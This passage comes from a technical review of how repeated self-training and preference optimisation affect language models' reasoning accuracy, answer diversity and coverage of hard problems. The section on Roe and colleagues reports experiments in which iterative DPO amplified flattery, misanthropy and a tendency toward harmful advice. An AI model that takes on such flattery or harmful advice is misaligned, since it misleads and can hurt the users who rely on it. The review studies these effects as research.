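They also found that training on answers pooled from all five rounds gave higher average accuracy than training on an equal number of attempts by the base model. The gain was 1.6 points for InternVL2.5-4B and 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL. This suggests that later rounds did more than repeat easy successes. However, the later models were more accurate, so the pooled set probably contained more correct answers as well as more varied ones.

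Leaving hard problems out of training does not always hurt performance on them. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on either all five levels of MATH or only the easiest three. The model trained on the easiest three scored 29.0% on level-4 problems, compared with 24.9% for the one trained on all five, and it also did better on level 5. GRPO learns from failures as well as successes, so the result may not carry over to filtered fine-tuning. It is still evidence against the idea that a shortage of hard examples is what limits accuracy on hard problems.

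*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest loss. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network. The correct answer was always 1, 2, 3 or −1 (no path), and the researchers gave the four classes equal numbers of questions and equal initial success. When the task was too hard for the model, accuracy on at least one class could fall to zero. The model's competence narrowed across problems, but easy problems did not crowd out hard ones, because all four classes began with the same success rate. With only four possible answers, the model may have drifted towards some of them, as in the small simulations of competing correct answers.

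### A plateau without crowding out

Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why gains level off that does not involve easy problems doing any harm. They derive a minimum success rate that the next round should reach with high probability. Leaving out a small correction, it is

next success rate ≥ 1 − γ − a / √(current success rate)

Here γ is the small share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and a shrinks as the number of questions per round grows. A better model gets more answers past the filter, so it has more data to train on and improves further. The benefit fades because the success rate cannot exceed 1, and the last term never reaches zero.

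With γ = 0.05 and a = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, a model that starts with a 30% success rate is guaranteed rates of 58%, 69%, 71% and 71% in the next four rounds. Most of the gain comes in the first round and almost none after the third, much as Ding and colleagues observed, even though the formula doesn't include competition between problems.

The formula gives only a lower limit. It also assumes that nearly every question has a success rate of at least some fixed fraction of the average, so the limit may not hold for a dataset with many nearly impossible problems. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, gains often slowed after two rounds even though they kept at most one correct answer per question. A plateau can therefore appear even when no easy problem counts more than once.

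The number of questions alone can determine whether accuracy rises or falls. On GSM8K, three rounds with 600 questions each lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 23.5%, while three rounds with 2,400 questions raised it to 30.7%. This supports the simpler explanation that the losses Ding and colleagues saw with one or two samples per problem came from too little data.

### Balance, information and quantity

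Ding and colleagues tested their explanation by adding to the training data the supplied solution for every problem the model had failed on all its attempts. Accuracy was higher than in the ordinary loop for every model and number of samples, and the losses with one or two samples were smaller. The additions made the data more balanced, but they also enlarged the dataset and gave the model reasoning it had not produced. With a weak model and one attempt per problem, much of the dataset would be supplied solutions, so the round would partly repeat round one.

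Making more attempts at hard problems improves the balance between easy and hard problems without bringing in outside reasoning. In another comparison, Ding and colleagues gave problems with a success rate below 50% up to 64 or 128 extra attempts. For Llama3-8B, this raised the share of training problems with a correct answer from 68.6% to 86.4% with the limit of 64 and 88.7% with the limit of 128. If the imbalance were the main obstacle, accuracy on MATH should have risen too.

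| Model | MATH, ordinary loop | Up to 64 extra attempts | Up to 128 extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 11.7% | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 31.1% | 33.1% | 25.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Three of the four models improved with 64 extra attempts. With 128, two scored lower than with the ordinary loop, although they had correct answers to more problems than before. Accuracy on the easier GSM8K rose for all four models at both settings, so the extra answers to hard problems improved performance most reliably on easy problems. Lucky answers may again be part of the reason. When Koh and colleagues favoured hard problems, flawed reasoning behind correct answers became 9% more common.

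The best evidence that the weight given to hard problems matters comes from Guo and colleagues, who repeated the model's few correct answers to hard problems without adding new solutions. This raised accuracy on their geometry test by 2.5 to 4.9 points in all four combinations of model and number of samples. But repetition also lengthens training, and they did not compare it with repeating randomly chosen answers.

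Removing easy answers was less successful. When Guo and colleagues capped the number of correct answers per problem at four, Qwen2-VL did better on the geometry test and InternVL2.5 did worse. When they dropped every problem that Qwen2-VL had solved on all 16 attempts, its average over three benchmarks was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary loop. If easy problems were crowding out hard ones, dropping them should have clearly improved the average, unless the loss of training data cancelled the gain.

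Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, left out easy problems from the start. They trained Qwen3-4B for one round, using only programming problems it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, and then measured pass@8 on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks.

| Training data | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 1.1% |
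| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8% |
| Correct answers from 4 samples, each using a different approach | 6.7% or 7.6% |
| Wrong answers from 4 samples, each using a different approach | 5.0% or 5.4% |

The last two rows have two figures because Gurung and colleagues tried two ways of getting the model to propose different approaches before writing its solutions. Even with no easy problems in the data, ordinary correct answers helped very little. Varied attempts helped much more, even when all of them were wrong. So if a loop's samples keep repeating the same approach, it could make little progress on hard problems even when it gives them as much weight as easy ones.

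### How to separate the explanations

A direct test of crowding out would hold the set of correct answers to hard problems fixed and vary the number of correct answers to easy problems. Researchers could train copies of the same model on the hard set plus zero, one, four or sixteen times as many easy answers, going through the data once each time. If accuracy on new hard problems fell as easy answers were added, the easy problems would be crowding out the hard ones. If accuracy stayed flat, the model's weakness on hard problems would come from having too little data on them. If accuracy rose, practice on easy problems would be carrying over to hard ones, as the curriculum view predicts.

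Explaining why supplied solutions help requires a different comparison. One copy of the model would get solutions to problems it had failed, and another would get the same number of solutions to problems it could already solve. Both would learn from outside reasoning, but only the first would get more balanced data. A third copy could train repeatedly on its own rare successes. A fourth could train repeatedly on randomly chosen answers for the same number of updates, which would show how much of the gain came from longer training.

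The test problems would need difficulty levels fixed in advance. If those levels were based on the base model's success rates, the model's pre-training score for the comparison would have to come from fresh samples. Otherwise, some problems would be rated hard only because the model had been unlucky on them, and its scores on those problems would seem to improve even without further training.

Researchers should also run several rounds restarting from the original model each time, and several continuing from the latest one. Ding and colleagues and Guo and colleagues always restarted, so one round's training data could affect the next only through the answers the model wrote. If a problem dropped out of the data, the next round still started with the original model's ability to solve it. In a loop that continues from the latest model, as RLVR does, damage to the weights could build up from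 round to round, and neither study could have detected this.

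## What repeated preference training does to diversity and difficulty

Each round of iterative DPO usually continues from the latest model instead of restarting, so experiments with it can show whether damage builds up in the weights. DPO also trains on pairs of answers, which changes how much easy and hard problems contribute to training.

### The DPO loss

Each training example consists of a problem, a correct answer y⁺ and an incorrect answer y⁻. DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref, and minimises

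loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the correct answer is under the current model than under the reference copy. The second does the same for the incorrect answer. Training is meant to widen the gap between the two. The constant β scales this gap, σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1.

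Before the first update, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.3, doubling the correct answer's probability and halving the incorrect answer's lowers the loss to 0.51. The gradient from a pair shrinks as the gap between its two logarithms widens, but it never reaches zero, because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further.

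The preference loss depends only on the correct answer's probability relative to the incorrect answer's. If the correct answer's probability halves while the incorrect answer's falls to a tenth, the loss still drops, to 0.48, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) guards against this kind of drift with a second term that makes the correct answer itself more likely.

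They also replace the reference copy with the latest model at the start of each round, so the loss limits drift within a round but not across rounds. If the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one rise tenfold per round, they rise 10,000-fold over four rounds.

### Which problems supply pairs

A preference pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer, so a problem with n samples and success rate p supplies at least one pair with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight samples, that is 99% at a success rate of 0.5, but 34% at 0.05 or 0.95. GRPO also gets a signal from a problem exactly when its samples include both correct and incorrect answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) skipped problems that supplied no pair, which removed roughly half of each batch with their mathematics dataset.

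The table applies the rule to the three example problems, with eight samples each.

| Success rate | Chance of at least one pair | Share of data, one pair per problem | Share of data, every possible pair | Share under filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57% | 30% | 23% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 52% | 65% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 18% | 12% | 3% |

DPO therefore favours problems of middling difficulty, while filtered fine-tuning favours easy ones. How strongly DPO favours them depends on how the developer builds the pairs. With 50 samples and one pair per problem, the three shares are nearly equal, because even the hardest problem yields a pair 92% of the time. If the developer uses every possible pair, the shares don't depend on the number of samples, because the expected number of pairs is proportional to p(1 − p).

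The weighting also partly corrects itself. As the model masters a problem, it stops producing the wrong answers needed to form pairs, so the problem drops out of the data. A problem it never solves provides no training data, as in filtered fine-tuning.

### Why equally good answers drift apart

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the ideal DPO solution, in which the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability depends only on the answer's reward. Two correct answers that start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would therefore keep their ratio of 2, as they do under the exact KL optimum.

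That derivation assumes a finite reward for each answer, whereas pairs based on correctness show only that the correct answer beats the incorrect one every time. If the training program picks the correct answer for each pair at random from the model's successes, the likelier of the two correct answers appears in two pairs out of three. In the simple softmax model from earlier, each pair initially raises the logit of its correct answer by the same amount. When the likelier answer's logit has risen by 0.67, the other's has risen by about 0.33, and the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 2 to about 2.8.

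With more training on the same pairs, the ratio in the simple model keeps growing and approaches 20 when β = 0.3. If the program used each distinct correct answer equally often, the ratio would stay at 2. So DPO can reduce variety among correct answers even though its ideal solution preserves it, and how much it does so depends partly on how the developer selects pairs.

### Higher accuracy, mostly from familiar solutions

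In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu and colleagues examined how repeated self-improvement, including iterative DPO, changes a model besides raising its accuracy. They trained Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In the first round, they used the supplied solutions. In later rounds, they drew 50 samples per problem and used one of three schemes: filtered fine-tuning, iterative DPO, or alternation between them. They ran up to five rounds, each continuing from the latest model.

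Accuracy rose in all 36 combinations of model, task and scheme. For the two mathematics sets, the table lists accuracy after the first round and the best accuracy reached later.

| Task and model | After round one | Filtered fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
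| MATH, Llama2-7B | 5.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MATH, Llama3-8B | 15.3% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Gains ranged from about 3 to 9 points on CommonsenseQA and from 0.6 to 4.6 points on MBPP, where 0.6 points is three problems. Picking the best round by test accuracy slightly inflates all of these figures. Some of the MATH gains are also uncertain, because the starting points implied by the charts in Wu and colleagues' paper differ from those in its table. For Mistral-7B, the starting point is 13.9% based on the chart but 11.6% in the table.

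Wu and colleagues then tested whether the later models had learned to solve harder problems. For Mistral-7B, they collected the test problems that a later model solved and the round-one model failed when both used greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest token. When they gave the round-one model up to 64 sampled attempts at each of these problems, it solved close to 100% of them at least once (pass@64) on all four tasks. They concluded that self-improvement mainly helps a model select correct answers it could already produce.

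The result supports that conclusion for the gains in single-attempt accuracy, except on CommonsenseQA, where questions have five options and random guessing would almost always find the right one within 64 attempts. On the other tasks, the result suggests that the round-one model could already solve most of the newly solved problems at least a few percent of the time.

But the test would have missed most small gains on problems the earlier model could not solve. If training raised a problem's success rate from 0 to 0.1, the later model would usually still fail it in a single attempt, so the problem would not enter the collection. Wu and colleagues did not report the later models' own pass@64, which would show whether coverage had grown or shrunk.

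### Less varied answers

To measure diversity, Wu and colleagues drew 50 answers per problem from Mistral-7B after each round and scored correct and incorrect answers separately. They calculated the share of short word sequences that were unique. They also used a language model to represent each answer as a list of numbers, then calculated how dissimilar the answers were on average. For GSM8K, they also calculated the share of equations that were unique. All three measures fell under all three schemes, for both correct and incorrect answers.

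The loss of variety is probably real, although part of the fall among correct answers could be an artefact of their growing number. A more accurate model produces more correct answers, and the share of unique items drops as a collection grows. If a model picks at random from ten equally likely equations, about 65% of the equations in ten draws will be unique, but only 44% in twenty. Incorrect answers, however, became fewer as accuracy rose. That should have raised their diversity scores, but those scores fell too. The average dissimilarity between answers also does not have this sample-size bias.

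Iterative DPO preserved slightly more variety than filtered fine-tuning on the dissimilarity measure. This difference may not be due to DPO itself, because filtered fine-tuning made three passes over its data at a learning rate five to ten times as high, while DPO made only one pass.

Qin and colleagues found the same decline over six rounds of standard iterative DPO with Mistral-7B, the baseline for their own method. The decline was steepest on easy problems. Variety among correct answers fell by 43.8% on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 19.7% on those it solved less than 20% of the time. Very easy problems produce few preference pairs, so how often training used them cannot alone explain this pattern. Pass@50 stayed stable, at about 98% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. This fits a narrowing of the answers to each problem, with little sign at k = 50 that the range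 of problems the model could solve had narrowed.

### Transfer to harder problems

Wu and colleagues also took the Mistral-7B models trained on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Filtered fine-tuning and the alternating scheme lowered overall accuracy over the rounds. Iterative DPO raised it, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which the researchers defined as

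relative gap = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

The relative gap between accuracy on level 1 and level 5 problems cannot support the inference that DPO improved performance on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The gap widens whenever accuracy on level 5 grows by a smaller proportion than accuracy on level 1, so the same gap can appear whether level 5 accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell.

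| | Level 1 | Level 5 | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 0.875 |
| Both levels improve | 60% | 6% | 0.90 |
| Only level 1 improves | 50% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Only level 5 gets worse | 40% | 4% | 0.90 |

The paper reports overall accuracy and the relative gap but not accuracy on level 5, so it does not show whether performance on the hardest problems fell. DPO may have neglected those problems without making the model worse at them, or it may even have improved accuracy at every level. The evidence of damage is stronger for the other two schemes because their overall accuracy fell, although the higher learning rate in their fine-tuning rounds may have contributed.

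The damage did not recur in a larger model. When Wu and colleagues ran the alternating scheme on Llama2-70B, answers to GSM8K problems again became less varied, but accuracy on MATH rose. They suggest that models may become able to transfer what they learn as they get larger. However, that run trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which might also have limited the damage.

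### A preference step that raised pass@10

Wang, Li and Lu (2024) reported a more favourable effect in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They added a DPO step to filtered fine-tuning. In each round, the current model wrote five solutions per GSM8K problem, they trained it with DPO on correct and incorrect ones, and the resulting model wrote new solutions. They then retrained the original model on the correct new solutions and the supplied ones.

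Flan-T5-Large, a model of about 770 million parameters, scored 30.8% on GSM8K after training on the supplied solutions, 35.6% after ordinary self-training and 37.4% with the DPO step. In the first round, the DPO step barely changed pass@1 but clearly raised pass@10, and the model produced more distinct correct solutions for the next stage, which may explain the gain. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO encourages answers that are both good and varied.

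The evidence for variety is weaker than it looks. The pass@1 scores come from the single answer the model gives when it always chooses the likeliest token, but the pass@10 scores come from random samples. DPO could have made random samples more accurate without changing that single answer. This would raise pass@10 and produce more correct solutions to keep, even if the model used no new methods.

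The finding is compatible with the decline Wu and colleagues measured. Pass@10 can rise while a model's solutions to each problem become more alike, and a single DPO step on a weak model may have a different effect from several rounds on a stronger one. Wang and colleagues also removed near-duplicate solutions, which reduces the extra training on common answers. They restarted from the original model, so damage from the DPO step could not build up in the weights.

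### When a trait grows from round to round

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested directly whether restarting matters, though for personality traits rather than problem-solving. They trained models to show one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or flattery, and then trained them repeatedly on their own answers. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later counted as amplification.

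When supervised training restarted from the original model each cycle, traits mostly persisted or faded. A few runs amplified them, but the effect was hard to reproduce. Repeating those runs with new random seeds produced amplification again in 43 of 170 attempts that reused the model first given the trait, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained that model.

In the first cycle of the DPO experiments, the preferred answers were 100 that showed the trait, and the rejected ones came from the original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In every later cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest checkpoint and the rejected ones still came from the original model. Training continued from the latest checkpoint, which also served as the new reference model. No judge compared the answers, so the latest model's answer was always preferred, which Roe and colleagues intended to represent users who consistently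 prefer newer models.

Under these conditions, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. Amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. But continuing from the latest checkpoint was not enough by itself, since supervised training on free-form documents produced no significant amplification even without restarts. The strongest growth required both accumulated weight changes and a preference that kept pushing in the same direction.

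Pairs based on correctness do not automatically supply such a preference, because both answers come from the same model. If a trait is equally common in correct and incorrect answers, the pushes for and against it cancel out on average. They do not cancel if one method is more reliable than another. Suppose a model uses coordinates in half its attempts at a geometry problem and similar triangles in the rest, and succeeds 60% of the time with coordinates and 40% with triangles. In 36% of random pairs, the correct answer uses coordinates and the incorrect one uses triangles. The reverse is true in 16%, and both answers use the same method in the remaining 48%. Repeated DPO would keep pushing the model towards coordinates, which raises accuracy but reduces variety.

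Amplifying a trait is also different from losing variety. In Roe and colleagues' study, the estimated average number of plausible next tokens rose as superstitious optimism grew, though it fell sharply in three runs where the answers also became much less coherent. The study therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that repeated DPO makes solutions to mathematics problems more alike. It suggests that restarting could limit a drift in one direction, but none of these studies tested whether restarting preserves the variety of correct solutions under DPO.

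### Measurements still missing

Wu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues provide good evidence that repeated DPO makes answers to the same problem more alike. There is much less evidence that it makes models worse at hard problems. *Reversal Is Structural* argues that the losses that occur while accuracy rises are systematic and concentrated in particular parts of a map of prerequisite mathematical concepts. If so, average accuracy at a difficulty level could hide losses on a few skills.

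The simplest improvement would be to publish accuracy at every difficulty level after every round, with the number of problems at each level. Pass@256 at the same levels would show whether the model had become less likely to solve hard problems in one attempt or could no longer solve them even in 256. To measure variety fairly, researchers should compare the same number of correct answers per problem in every round and count distinct methods as well as distinct wording.

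Researchers could then find the cause by training three copies of a model with iterative DPO. The first would continue from the latest model and update its reference model each round, the second would continue from the latest model but keep the original reference, and the third would restart from the original model each round. If only the first lost coverage, the changing reference would be the likely cause. If the first two lost coverage but the third did not, accumulated changes to the weights would be the better explanation. A loss in all three would suggest that the preference pairs were the cause, and repeating the experiment with each distinct correct answer used equally often would show whether the models had been trained too often on common answers.

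## Whether learning some problems damages others

Neglecting some problems in training cannot by itself lower coverage. If each problem had its own weights, the success rate on an unsolved problem would not change, and training on a problem the model sometimes solves would, on average, raise the success rate on that problem. Since pass@256 declined, training on some problems must therefore have affected performance on others.

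Most studies measure those declines on test problems outside the training data. If learning one problem did not affect performance on others, training would leave every score on such a test unchanged. Both the usual gain in pass@1 and the loss in pass@256 are therefore spillover between problems. The dispute is about when spillover does harm, and whether the harm is mostly to performance on hard problems.

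### How an update reaches another problem

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive how a small update on one answer changes the probability of another. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the effect on answer y′ to problem x′ is

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × K × A(x, y)

K = ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. K, the dot product of two gradients, is positive if the weight changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely, and negative if they make y′ less likely.

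Reinforcing a correct answer to one problem therefore makes a correct answer to another less likely if K is negative. Penalising a wrong answer has the same effect if K is positive, for instance because the wrong answer shares steps with a correct answer elsewhere. In the earlier two-task bandit, with success rates of 30% and 5%, K is −0.67. One update on the strong task with an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weak task's success rate from 5% to about 4.7%.

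### Coverage falls within one pass through the data

Calculating K for every pair of answers in a language model requires too much compute, so Nguyen and colleagues tracked changes in probability instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose, but average pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. At 64 problems per step, the model had trained on only about half of the problems by step 300, so repeated practice on the same problems cannot explain the loss.

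The probing set used to measure interference contained four answers from the base model to each training problem. As training went on, the model became less likely to produce the correct answers in this set, and each update caused larger changes in the probabilities of answers outside its batch.

This measure can exaggerate the damage, because the base model's correct answers can become less likely even as the model gets better at the problem. In the earlier geometry example, suppose training raises the share of solutions using coordinates from 30% to 65% and lowers the share using similar triangles from 30% to 5%. The success rate rises, but the average log probability of the base model's correct answers falls by 0.51. With long written solutions, a change in wording can also lower this average.

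The researchers also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run. Pass@128 tended to fall more between two checkpoints when the earlier one's correct test answers lost more probability. The correlation was strong, but both quantities change as training continues, so checkpoints far apart could show large changes in each even if neither caused the other. Comparing only pairs separated by the same number of steps would be a fairer test.

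The table shows coverage before and after GRPO in three models, as pass@1024 on the two AIME sets and pass@256 on the others.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.9 → 67.8 | 67.8 → 64.1 | 95.6 → 95.0 | 70.7 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81.8 → 84.8 | 67.6 → 58.6 | 96.0 → 92.8 | 66.9 → 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.7 → 49.3 | 48.2 → 25.3 | 91.4 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |

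Pass@1 rose in all 12 cases, and coverage fell in ten. One exception is the 7B model on AIME 2024, where pass@1024 rose from 81.83% to 84.77%. This gain is less than one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence that coverage grew, but several of the losses are equally small. The largest loss, for Llama on AIME 2025, is about seven problems.

### The switch from code to ordinary language

The Minerva results suggest how a habit learned on some problems could damage others. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason by writing Python code and sometimes in ordinary language. During GRPO, the models switched almost entirely to ordinary language, which had at first been more accurate than code on the training problems but less accurate on Minerva.

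This would mean that narrowing within problems had led to narrowing across them, since training dropped a method that did worse on the training problems but better on a different set. However, the 1.5B model's pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0% during the same run, so a user with one attempt still gained.

The evidence also shows only that the model's shift away from writing code coincided with its loss of coverage on Minerva. Nguyen and colleagues did not report making the trained model write code again. If doing so restored its coverage, the model would have kept the ability to solve those problems with code and lost only the tendency to use it.

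### Why the usual safeguards miss the damage

GRPO usually includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion (here 20%) in one update. Clipping applies only to answers in the current batch. In the GRPO run, the size of changes beyond this limit stayed stable on training answers but grew on the probing set, where clipping did not apply.

Another weakness of the standard KL penalty is that an answer the trained model no longer writes contributes almost nothing to it, because the penalty averages over the trained model's own answers. If a correct answer had a probability of 0.2 under the base model, removing it entirely and sharing its probability among the other answers, in proportion to their existing probabilities, would add only 0.22 to this "reverse" KL divergence. A "forward" KL divergence, which averages over the base model's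 answers, would grow without limit as the answer's probability approached zero.

Nguyen and colleagues ran GRPO without the reverse KL penalty, so they did not test its effect. Their method, SELF, uses a forward KL penalty instead and trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. The argument against reverse KL is reasonable when the penalty is weak, but as shown earlier, the exact optimum under reverse KL preserves the ratios among correct answers.

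### Less variety on questions the model has never solved

Song and colleagues found cleaner evidence of spillover by treating reinforcement learning as a way of sampling answers. A run that draws 16 answers per question in each epoch has drawn 160 per question after ten epochs. They compared the number of training questions the run had solved at least once by then with the number the unchanged base model solved in 160 attempts per question. They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, and two datasets, one of 7,500 easier questions and one of 3,840 harder ones.

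During reinforcement learning, the model at first solved more questions than the base model did with the same number of samples, but its progress slowed and it eventually fell behind. If learning one question had no effect on the others, the two totals would match on average, because the model's chance of solving a question would not change until it first solved that question. The early lead is therefore evidence that learning some questions helped the model solve others, and the later shortfall is evidence that it also made others harder to solve.

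A modest loss on each question could produce such a shortfall. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it has an 80% chance of at least one correct answer in 160 attempts. If training on other questions halves that rate, the chance falls to 55%.

They also counted distinct final answers, using eight samples per epoch. The model in training gave fewer distinct answers than the base model, even on questions it had never solved. They call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

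This is better evidence of spillover than the falling probabilities in the probing set. A question with no correct answers has supplied no reward signal, so the model's answers to it can change only because of training on other questions. Changes in wording also don't affect a count of final answers.

The questions that remain unsolved may differ between the trained and base models, so the two averages may cover questions of different difficulty. Comparing only questions that neither model has solved would remove this difference. Fewer distinct wrong answers could also mean that the trained model has stopped making silly mistakes, which would be an improvement. But the shortfall in solved questions suggests that it also lost some useful variety.

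### When learning one problem helps another

Learning some problems can greatly improve performance on others. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5B Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded, so training on this task alone taught it nothing. When half the training problems used networks with five branches of five points, it learned to solve the large networks too. A model trained only on the smaller networks solved about 65% of the large ones.

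Other easy problems did not help. A training mix that included two-branch networks taught the model to explore only two branches before answering, which is useless when there are ten. Networks whose branches had only two points taught it to look up the answer without searching. Easy problems helped only when they required the same procedure as the hard ones.

Transfer can also occur between less similar problems. In *DRIVE* (2025), a model's success rate on one programming problem rose from 12% to 36.7% when it trained on that problem and three others, and it improved more slowly when trained on that problem alone. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a general explanation. In its measurements, errors were mostly specific to individual problems and cancelled out across a batch, while training consistently reinforced structure that many problems shared.

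### Mixing easy and hard problems

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing crowding out in *POPE*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, both alone and mixed with easier ones. The model had previously failed all 128 attempts at each hard problem.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
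| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Adding easy problems sharply reduced the model's improvement on the hard ones, though it still did better on them than at the start. But the easy problems improved its score on AIME 2025.

Dilution may explain part of the effect. If the runs had equal numbers of steps, the model practised each hard problem only about a fifth as much with the last mixture as it did when training on hard problems alone. But dilution should mostly slow progress, so it probably doesn't fully explain why pass@32 on the hard problems levelled off at a lower value when the mixture included easy ones.

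A smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem suggests that similarity between the problems matters. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A closely related problem that was equally easy did much less harm. According to the paper's text, it helped slightly, but according to a figure caption, the hard problem still took many more steps than it did alone.

### Harm in both directions

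Barakat and colleagues measured whether problems conflict in two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each problem from MATH, they took the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient over all problems. The dot products were positive for easy problems and mostly negative for hard ones, so an update that raises average accuracy would tend to lower success on the hard problems.

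The setup partly favours this result. The researchers left out problems of medium difficulty, and easy problems outnumbered hard ones by 5 to 1 for one model and 22 to 1 for the other. The average gradient therefore mostly reflected the easy problems. The researchers also used only gradients from the final hidden layer.

Their training experiment is more convincing, and it showed harm in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8, which gives more weight to hard problems. Over five runs, average pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. On any single problem, pass@8 and pass@1 rise or fall together, so the model must have improved on some problems and become worse at others.

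In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on only easy or only hard problems can reduce its coverage, measured by pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts). After 512 steps on easy problems, pass@128 had fallen by 1.8 to 4.7 points across all three benchmarks. After 512 steps on hard problems, it had risen slightly on two benchmarks and fallen slightly on the third. When they extended the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, coverage declined because the model lost more of the problems the base model could solve, even as it kept gaining ones the base model could not.

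Interference can therefore damage a model's ability on easy problems as well as hard ones. The model tends to lose ability on problems that contribute little to its updates, and in ordinary success-driven training these are more often the hard ones.

### Model size and breadth of data

It is unclear whether interference shrinks as models grow. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen and colleagues report stronger negative interference in the 7B Qwen model than in the 1.5B one. The larger model also lost more coverage on three of the four benchmarks, but its average loss across all four was smaller (3.9 points versus 4.5).

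*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports the opposite trend during pretraining. In a 20-million-parameter model, gradients from ordinary text often overlapped by chance with the direction needed for a rare task. Their average similarity was 0.10, compared with almost exactly zero in a 1-billion-parameter model. More weights may leave more room to learn tasks separately, but pretraining supplies the correct next token every time, so this result does not show what happens when a model learns from its own successes.

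Broader data helps in some settings. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training models on a broad set of visual puzzles and games improved their performance on other tasks, while training on a narrow set could reduce it. In the worst cases, the model had learned a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong elsewhere, much as in the two-branch search. Breadth within mathematics did not prevent the coverage losses after training on 40,000 problems.

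Two other studies suggest that reinforcement learning causes less conflict between tasks than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found much less interference between reinforcement learning updates, and *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that conflict between weight changes grew more slowly with reinforcement learning. The second paper attributes this partly to advantage estimates that shrink as training proceeds, which makes the updates smaller. Smaller updates do less damage but may also teach less, so a fair comparison would use models that had improved equally on the trained tasks.

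Low measured conflict can also be misleading. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and question answering had near-zero similarity across the whole model, yet mathematics performance later dropped. The gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and consistently agreed in others.

### Separating the weights

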